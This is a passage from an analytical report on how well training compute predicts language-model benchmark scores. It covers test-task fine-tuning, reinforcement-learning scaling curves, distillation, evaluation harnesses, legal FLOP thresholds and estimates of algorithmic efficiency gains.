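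| Test | Options scored by probability | Model picks a letter |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 |

The questions are the same in both columns, so the newer models' lead must come from handling multiple choice better, not from knowing more. Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU before fine-tuning but afterwards followed roughly the same curve as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Part of the gap between Pythia-12B and phi-2 may have the same cause, although phi-2 was not in the study.

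Practice also lowers the amount of compute at which scores start to rise. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to climb at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP before practice and at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 23 times less, after practice on 64,000 examples. A seemingly sudden ability can therefore appear with much less compute if the model has seen the task format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate recent progress. After the adjustment, the improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute was five to six times smaller. This conclusion holds only if, after fine-tuning, more training on the task would not raise any model's score. The results for MMLU and GSM8K fit that assumption, but the models are now old, and the study ends in mid-2024.

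The newer models' lead is still real, because a model that solves arithmetic problems without further training is more useful than one that needs 600,000 examples first. The adjustment removes a gain from data that would otherwise look like better use of compute on a scaling curve.

### Practice is not contamination

A contaminated model has been trained on the test questions, so it can recall answers without being able to solve similar problems. A model can also be trained on the test task without using any test questions. For example, OpenAI used GSM8K's training set to train GPT-4, and the questions in that set are different from those in the test.

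The fine-tuning results suggest that practice contributed more than contamination to the gap between older and newer models. If the newer models had memorised MMLU's answers, practice on other questions shouldn't have let the older ones catch up. Memorising also doesn't explain why the lead on ARC and HellaSwag appeared only when the researchers changed the format.

Newer benchmarks provide a further check. When Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard in 2024, it gave contamination as one reason and named GSM8K and TruthfulQA as affected. It regarded GPQA, whose questions are behind an access barrier, and MuSR, then a new reasoning test, as clean. Newer models led at equal compute on these as well:

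| Test | Lead of newer models | Gap after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

Practice explains practically the whole lead on GPQA and MuSR, but only part of it on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, where the remaining gap is statistically significant. One likely reason is that the practice material differed from these two tests. MMLU-Pro offers ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro down to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which is no longer significant. MATH Level 5 contains far more formulas than the problems the models practised on. Real improvements or some contamination could also explain the remaining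 gap, and contamination is hard to detect when developers keep their training data secret.

### Why mathematics and code stand out

Of the tests that these studies share, GSM8K and HumanEval are the most sensitive to data. Newer models led by 19 points on GSM8K, which was a quarter of the gap between the best and worst models, compared with 15% on MMLU. HumanEval had the largest error of any accuracy test in Liu and colleagues' table once they used all features, and its loss responded most to the share of code. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge depend much less on data when the model doesn't have to pick a letter. MMLU is in between, since much of its sensitivity comes from the answer format.

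One reason is that datasets differ more in their specialised content than in everyday language. Almost any collection of web pages contains enough descriptions of ordinary events to prepare a model for HellaSwag. The share of code can range from almost none of a dataset to all of it, and worked maths problems are rare unless a developer adds them.

A small amount of the right text can also raise a score by many points. The mathematics problems that let older models catch up contained about 200 million tokens, and each model trained on them three times. For Llama 2 7B, which had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, this added 0.03%. A formula based only on the total number of operations cannot account for the gain, because that total barely changed.

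All-or-nothing scoring of programs and arithmetic answers makes the effect larger, for the reason given in the first section. On HellaSwag, the model only has to prefer the right ending to three wrong ones.

Data may also explain part of the developer effects that Mertens and colleagues measured, but their regression doesn't include what data each model was trained on. Measuring how much of a developer's advantage comes from its data would require training the same architecture on several developers' datasets, and most companies don't release theirs.

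## Does pretraining compute still predict scores after post-training and long reasoning?

Developers can also raise a model's scores without more pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5. The company's reasoning model o1-high, which was probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77% and 95%. In a joint analysis, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that the additional training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

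Based on the average slopes Epoch found across published models, spending that 10% on more pretraining would have gained OpenAI about 0.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.7 on MATH Level 5. The actual gains were 29 and 45 points. Both models have the same pretraining compute, so a chart of scores against pretraining compute would show one directly above the other.

### What the pretraining figure leaves out

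Counting only pretraining compute used to introduce little error. According to researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and more pretraining compute fairly reliably produced a stronger model. Since then, developers have put much more effort into other uses of compute.

Reinforcement learning contributed the most to o1's gains. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition in 8,000 steps of such training, which used much less compute than pretraining the base model. The joint analysis puts the amount at a fifth of the pretraining compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at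 3.75%, or 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour).

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher", usually the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger model, Behemoth. The student's compute figure normally leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and generate its outputs.

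Synthetic data raises the same problem, because a stronger model writes some of the student's training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI and its co-authors call a relatively extreme case. That figure doesn't include the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

Reasoning models also use more compute to answer a question, because they write out long working first. A model with N active parameters uses about 2N operations per token, so one with 100 billion needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens and 4 × 10¹⁵ for one of 20,000. The longer answer takes 40 times the compute and may be right far more often, but the model's training compute is the same.

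### How scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute

Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own. Khatri and colleagues, most of them then at Meta, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study them and fitted this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The formula is the logistic curve from the first section, with R₀ as its floor and A as its ceiling.

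Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the earliest 1,500 hours, and the second half followed it closely. The fitted ceiling was 64.5% using data up to 50,000 hours and 65.5% using the whole run. Three runs of a smaller experiment suggest that such ceilings are accurate to about 2 points, so the difference is within that margin. They also forecast the performance of Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and the results again matched closely.

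These are good forecasts over a short range of compute. With the fitted B of 1.7, a model has made 91% of its total gain at four times C_mid and 97% at eight times, so doubling the compute at that point changes the score very little. The shape of the curve still matters, because a power law fitted to the same half of the run implied a ceiling of 100%.

The ceiling also depends on the training method. In an early version of their method, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. They also found that some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more. A curve fitted to one developer's reinforcement learning is therefore little help in predicting another's results.

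Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared models of different sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted a straight line for each size:

log(share of wrong answers) = −k × log(compute) + E

If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the share of wrong answers by about a fifth, for example from 60% to 48%. The slope k grows with model size but starts to level off beyond 32 billion parameters. The slope predicted for the 72-billion-parameter model from the smaller ones was close to the true one. R² was above 0.99, and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same form. But each model size has its own E, which sets the level of the line, so the result supports predicting the rate of improvement more than predicting the score itself.

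Both studies tested their curves on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Benchmarks of other skills are harder to predict. Tan and colleagues' mathematics training barely improved programming and science scores, and the larger models got worse on logic puzzles.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly forecast performance on other skills. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and checked them up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. R² during fitting averaged above 0.99. Forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for programming and planning were much less reliable.

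An S-curve and a straight line in log compute fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off as the S-curve predicted. At step 200, a developer could not have used the fit to choose between the curves, even for a forecast over a factor of two.

### What the pretrained model still contributes

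How well reinforcement learning works depends on the pretrained model it starts from. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, Llama 4 Scout outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

To measure the dependence, one would need to vary both stages, which is very expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pretrained transformers with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of move-by-move reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they derived this law:

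score = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

L is the loss after pretraining, and f is the score that a model with that loss reaches at a reference amount of reinforcement learning, C_ref, set at 10²⁰ FLOP. C_RL is the actual amount. The function g gives the points gained per tenfold increase in C_RL, and it depends on the number of parameters N and the number of pretraining tokens D. Pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and increases the gain from further reinforcement learning.

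Pretraining loss was a very strong predictor of the final score. Among runs with equal reinforcement-learning compute, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The scores are read off each run's fitted line, which removes some of the noise. Pretraining loss predicted scores better at high reinforcement-learning compute than before reinforcement learning began.

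Chess puzzles have a single right answer and the models were tiny, so the constants won't carry over to language models. The pattern reappeared when Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to snapshots taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens into pretraining. Pretraining seems to remain a good predictor when all models get the same post-training. Post-training differs among published models, which is why two models with the same pretraining can score 29 points apart.

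### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a newer model trained with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although the exact amounts are uncertain. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before.

Epoch's explanation is that reasoning methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by roughly ten times. In its example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new methods would achieve about the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. OpenAI could presumably have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5,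 but Epoch thinks the company was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough problems to train on.

Epoch judges that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but gives no benchmark scores for either model. The comparison therefore supports a reversal of the usual order but doesn't show its size.

GPT-4.5 doesn't seem to have been a failure of pretraining, but nobody outside OpenAI can settle whether it did better or worse than its compute predicts, because its training compute hasn't been published. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above it, assuming it used only ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Mertens and colleagues' regression used a much higher outside estimate and put GPT-4.5 below its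 predicted score.

GPT-4.5's ranking also depends on the skill. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI finds that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At the average slope on GPQA Diamond, tripling compute corresponds to a gain of about 6 points, so differences in post-training could easily outweigh differences in compute among those models.

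### One model, several scores

So far, this report has used one score per model on each benchmark. But that score also depends on how many attempts the model gets, how long it may reason, which tools it can use, and the harness (the software that runs the test).

Allowing more attempts can raise a score more than additional training does. On BoxNet, a planning task, Cheng and colleagues' base model solved 3.8% of problems in one attempt and 34% when a problem counted as solved if any of 1,024 attempts succeeded. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, those figures rose to 9.9% and 51%. On many other tasks, especially in mathematics, the same kind of training raised the score for one attempt but lowered it for 1,024, so whether reinforcement learning appears to have helped can depend on which measure a developer chooses.

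In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra provided a more extreme example on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and passes on only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested six levels of reasoning effort:

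| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All twelve scores come from the same trained model, so training compute is the same for each. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but hardly changes it with the Provider Adapter because every score there is close to the maximum.

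Compute at answering time isn't a simple predictor of scores here either. With the Standard harness, the best result was also the cheapest, at about $26,000, compared with $50,000 for the run with no reasoning effort. Perhaps a model that works out the rules early wastes fewer turns. The 99.9% run with the Provider Adapter cost even less, about $19,000. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, gains typically level off with longer reasoning, but Astra's score fell when reasoning effort rose from "none" to "low".

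Comparisons between models are misleading when the harness also differs. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled scores. In a dataset that mixes harnesses, that difference would look like an effect of whatever else distinguishes the models, including their compute.

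### Would total compute restore the relationship?

Counting the compute from every stage, instead of pretraining alone, would change almost nothing for o1-high. Adding 10% to GPT-4o's compute moves the model by 0.04 on a scale where a tenfold increase counts as 1. The compute used to answer questions is even smaller. Answering all 198 GPQA Diamond questions at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP each takes 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

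A FLOP of reinforcement learning can improve performance much more than a FLOP of pretraining, and an unweighted sum of the two ignores this difference. In Epoch's illustration, the two routes to the same performance cost $202 million and $22 million. A formula with a separate term for each stage, like Shen and colleagues' law, can describe such a difference.

Total compute might again predict leading language models' scores fairly well if developers used similar methods and divided compute in similar, near-optimal ways. In the same way, pretraining compute alone is enough to predict loss when every model divides it well between parameters and tokens. In Shen and colleagues' projections for chess, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose slowly with model size, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million.

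The split of training compute between pretraining and reasoning training was still changing in 2025. A joint analysis by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch expected that reasoning training could sustain this pace for little more than another year, because reinforcement learning would soon make up much of the total training compute.

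Even the total is hard to define. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP and distils it into a student with 10²⁴. Ignoring the cost of running the teacher, the student's compute is:

- 10²⁴ FLOP if only its own training counts;
- 1.1 × 10²⁵ if the teacher's compute is shared equally among ten students;
- 1.01 × 10²⁶ if the student is charged for the whole teacher.

A model's training compute also depends on whether experiments are counted. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, which would reverse their ranking by final training compute.

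To test whether any such total predicts scores, researchers would need to know the compute used for each stage of each model, including the compute used for teacher models, synthetic data and the models that grade attempts. They would also need the answer length, number of attempts and harness for each score. Developers publish little of this. Even complete records might not separate the effect of pretraining from the rest, because companies that spend more on pretraining tend to spend more on everything else.

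A designed experiment would avoid that problem. A developer could take snapshots from several pretraining runs, give each one several amounts of reinforcement learning, and test every resulting model at several answer lengths with the same test harness. Shen and colleagues did much of this for chess, but nobody has published an equivalent for large language models on standard benchmarks. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of the main analysis in their large survey, so it can't substitute for such an experiment.

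### Legal thresholds set in FLOP

Some laws use training compute to decide which models get extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set the threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models at 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order under President Biden, since revoked, also used a compute threshold. It counted only pretraining and post-training, while the EU's count also includes synthetic data generation.

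A capable model can stay below a compute threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1-Zero, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting active parameters. Adding a fifth for reinforcement learning brings R1-Zero's total to about 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the EU threshold. A student model can also stay below the threshold when it is distilled from a teacher above it.

Epoch AI and its co-authors argue for keeping compute thresholds because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable across companies. They add that the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing first in the models with the most compute. A threshold only has to pick out models worth examining, which is much easier than predicting their scores. They would still update what counts as compute and combine the thresholds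 with direct tests of what models can do, or regulate applications and companies as well as models.

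## Can a curve fitted on past models forecast new ones?

In the controlled experiments in earlier sections, researchers predicted the performance of larger models built with a recipe they already had. Next year's models will use untried recipes, but a curve fitted to past models can still forecast their performance if better methods barely change the performance achieved with a given amount of compute, or change it at a steady, known rate.

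### The upper edge of the scores

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for a relationship that might still hold when training recipes change. They collected scores for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested over 2,000 more themselves. Most of the models are fine-tuned versions of far fewer base models. The main analysis covers six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MATH Level 5, BBH, MuSR and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly.

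All versions of one base model have the same pretraining compute, but their scores vary widely. So Zhang and colleagues estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute stay below. It has the form of a logistic curve:

boundary = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + β × log₁₀ C)))

C is the base model's compute, y₀ is the floor, and y₀ + H is the ceiling. The constants a and β set the position and steepness, and β can't be negative.

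Zhang and colleagues fitted this curve by minimizing a penalty called the pinball loss. A model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve, while a model below adds only 0.02 times its distance. Raising the curve slightly therefore lowers the total penalty until 98% of the models are below it, or 49 for every one above. Ordinary least squares would put the curve through the middle of the scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted curve reaches 83% on IFEval, 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and on MuSR, and 42% on GPQA.

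A boundary is steadier than an average because it hardly depends on how many weak models people upload. Suppose 100 models with the same compute have scores spread evenly between 20% and 50%. Their average is 35% and their 98th percentile is 49.4%. If people then upload 100 failed fine-tunes that all score 20%, the average drops to 27.5%, but the 98th percentile drops only to 48.8%.

The 98th percentile is a better choice than the top score, which tends to rise as more models are tested and can depend on a single outlier. For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%.

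The boundary is of little use for predicting any one model's score. It doesn't show how far below the line a typical model falls, and two models with equal compute can score 40 points apart and both be consistent with it. It is better read as a very good result for a given compute budget, since by definition only about one model in 50 exceeds it. If attempts were independent, a developer would need about 35 of them for an even chance of getting above the line. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless describe the boundary as what a developer can expect to reach "with high probability".

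### Three months ahead

Zhang and colleagues tested the boundaries over time by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods, then fitting the curves on one period and checking them on the next. The first period ended in June 2024, and the other three lasted three months each, up to March 2025.

Of the four fits compared, the simple S-curve forecast new models best. It was meant to lie above 98% of them, and the actual share differed from that target by 2.2 percentage points on average. The average error was 2.4 points for a spline and 2.8 for a step function, both more flexible curves, and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

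These errors are shares of models, not points on a benchmark, and they make the flat line look better than it is. At most 100% of models can be below a line, so a line far too high for small models still misses the 98% target by only 2 percentage points. The pinball loss accounts for how far scores are from the line, and on that measure the S-curve beat the flat line by 21%.

The boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR were stable, with coverage within 2 points of the target in every test. In the earliest test, too many new models exceeded the old boundary on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

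This is good evidence for short forecasts within a known range of compute. Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only where the two periods overlapped in compute, so they didn't test extrapolation to more compute. Many models in neighbouring periods also share a base model. Llama 3 8B, for example, has over 100 fine-tuned versions in each of the four periods. The test therefore mainly shows that new fine-tunes of familiar base models rarely beat the best old ones, which is easier to predict than the performance of new base models.

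A longer check used about 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that weren't on the leaderboard. The old boundaries remained above nearly all of them, again except on MATH Level 5. But of the 1,346 new models for which the paper lists base families, at least 1,051 were built on bases from 2024 or earlier. Boundaries that few models cross may also be too high.

### Why mathematics moved

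Zhang and colleagues measured the drift with a second set of curves based on release date and number of parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they estimate these boundaries at the start and end of the data:

| Benchmark | Earliest | Latest | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 1.8 |

Part of this change comes from extra compute. The models are the same size, but Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion, so the newer models used about nine times the compute. At the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro, that increase would raise a score from 15% to about 27%. Better methods probably account for much of the remaining rise to 52%, and for far more of the change in mathematics.

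Post-training is a likely reason for the difference. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so improved fine-tuning has more room to raise scores on those two. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the new models against compute, the mathematics boundary had risen mainly among models trained with high compute, with little sign of a general rise among those trained with less.

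For leading models, including closed ones, the GPQA Diamond boundary rises clearly with compute, but MATH Level 5 shows no pattern. The relationship can also disappear as a benchmark ages. On an older version of the leaderboard, scores on tests such as GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between periods and then stopped improving. By the third period, only one of six tests, MMLU, had a clear link between compute and the boundary.

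### Putting a rate on better methods

If a new method reaches the same score with a sixth of the compute, the whole curve shifts left by a factor of six. A forecaster who knew how far the curve shifts each year could correct for it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure that shift across many benchmarks at once. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's general capability G and the benchmark's difficulty D:

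score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(G − D)))

The constant s sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared if those benchmarks have enough other models in common. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The next step separates compute from methods:

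G = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k within Llama families, where the methods stay nearly constant, and used the average of 0.168 to calculate b for every model with a compute estimate. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

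The estimate depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

Ho and colleagues can't explain why more compute seems to have improved performance so little in the Llama 3.1 family. The result is stranger because the small Llama 3 models were trained on extra tokens per parameter, as described in the third section, which should have made the slope steeper.

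Their other methods gave an equally wide range. Estimating k from all models at once, whatever their recipe, gave a gain of 2.7× a year. A regression on compute and release date gave 20×. Directly comparing earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute gave 2× to 400× a year, depending on the level of capability. Such comparisons can be badly wrong over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with what they estimate was a fifth of the compute. Compounded monthly, that would be a gain of more than 200 million× a year.

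### Estimates from 3× to 60×

Several other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three. Epoch AI earlier found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, or 2.8× a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× in 2025, and a study based on falling prices estimated about 3×.

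MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures, 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that were the most compute-efficient of their time and includes gains from post-training. "Catch-up" progress means reaching a level that other models have already reached. This can take much less compute than getting there first, partly because a small model can learn from a larger one whose compute isn't counted in the small model's total.

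Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 overview, concludes that the gain is severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name.

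A steady yearly rate of efficiency gain may not exist. As the section on architectures explained, some inventions save more compute at larger budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one such invention can look like a series of new ones as budgets grow. In that section's example, the multiplier grew as the 0.1 power of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the invention adds an apparent efficiency gain of 17% every year, which would stop if budgets stopped growing.

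The estimate of 6× also seems hard to reconcile with the boundaries that barely moved. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found, a sixfold gain in efficiency would raise a score from 50% to 65% within a year. One explanation is that the gains are uneven across skills. Ho and colleagues average over many skills, including mathematics and programming, while the stable boundaries come mostly from tests of knowledge and general reasoning. The MMLU-Pro results fit this explanation, since Mertens and colleagues found almost no shared progress on that test between their last two periods.

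### Half of progress, or most of it?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at about 5× a year for the most compute-intensive models. Combined with a 6× gain in efficiency, that has the same effect as 30 times the compute with unchanged methods. The two factors multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms:

compute's share = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 6) = 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.79) = 47%

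The forecaster Eli Lifland does the same calculation in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* with 4.5× for compute and 6.3× for software, which gives compute a 45% share and software 55%. The result is only as certain as the efficiency estimate. If efficiency grew 2× a year, compute's share would be 70%, and at 20× it would be 35%.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. In their data, frontier compute grew 5,000-fold, and shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient. Applying the same formula to these figures gives compute a share of 81%, within their range.

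The two studies disagree much less about efficiency than about compute. The midpoints of Mertens and colleagues' first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so a 7.5-fold efficiency gain is roughly 3.5× a year, well within Ho and colleagues' range. But at 5× a year, compute would have grown only about 13-fold in that time.

Most of the 5,000-fold increase in compute comes from the choice to compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and from one compute estimate. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 and, by Epoch's estimate, used about 27 times as much compute, so that part of the increase is a difference between two companies. The remaining factor of 190 depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. If GPT-4.5 used only ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as tmychow assumed, the total increase is 270-fold and compute's share is 74%. If the comparison also starts from GPT-4, the increase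 is tenfold and compute's share is 53%, close to the result from Ho and colleagues' estimate.

Some of the remaining difference arises because the two estimates are defined differently. Mertens and colleagues' factor of 7.5 covers only progress that all developers share, while Ho and colleagues' b includes everything except compute. Ho and colleagues' data also run to late 2025 and include reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues mostly left out.

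Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an older study of image recognition, found that the apparent importance of better methods also depends on the performance target. Early methods could reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods look unimportant. For a hard target, early methods might have needed an impossible amount of compute, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

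### Compute or the calendar?

Release date is an obvious alternative to compute as a predictor. It is public, and for leading models it reflects both larger budgets and better methods.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared the two on 38 models and the same six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted curves on the earlier groups and predicted the next one. For compute, they used a version adjusted for models trained on unusually many tokens per parameter. Some forecasts went straight from the predictor to the benchmark. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either the first principal component of the models' other scores or their Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of answers. These are the root-mean-square errors in points:

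| Forecast | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| All models, direct | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| Leading models, direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Leading models, through first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Leading models, through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |

Compute predicts performance clearly better than release date for models in general, because developers release small and large models at the same time. For leading models, the two predict about equally well in direct forecasts, but release date is better when the forecast uses a general measure of capability as an intermediate step.

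Pimpale and colleagues note that the results for leading models rest on few data points. The two columns also cover different models. In the compute column, a model counts as leading if no model with less compute beat it, so a good small model qualifies. In the date column, a model must beat every model released before it.

For their actual forecasts of agent benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates because developers no longer publish the compute of most leading models.

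A forecaster would ideally use both training compute and release date as predictors, but the two rose together among leading models, so past data can barely separate their effects. If log compute and release date have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each one's coefficient is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

The constants from Ho and colleagues' three Llama families give nearly the same forecast if compute keeps growing 5× a year. The best models would improve by 0.59 units a year with the constants from Llama, 0.58 with those from Llama 2 and 0.59 with those from Llama 3.1. If compute stopped growing, the forecasts would be 0.30, 0.26 and 0.40 units a year. All three sets of constants fit the past trend about equally well, but their forecasts differ when compute budgets change, which is when a company or government would most want a forecast.

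Forecasts based on release dates go wrong when progress speeds up or slows down. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to leading models as of September 2024 would have made slightly low predictions for the following year. They chose that date as the hardest case, just before reasoning models appeared. A curve based on pretraining compute would also have been unreliable, since o1-high used about the same amount of pretraining compute as GPT-4o, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

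In hindsight, their data suggest that the trend roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But the doubling is uncertain, because their method also detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none.

### The missing numbers for 2026

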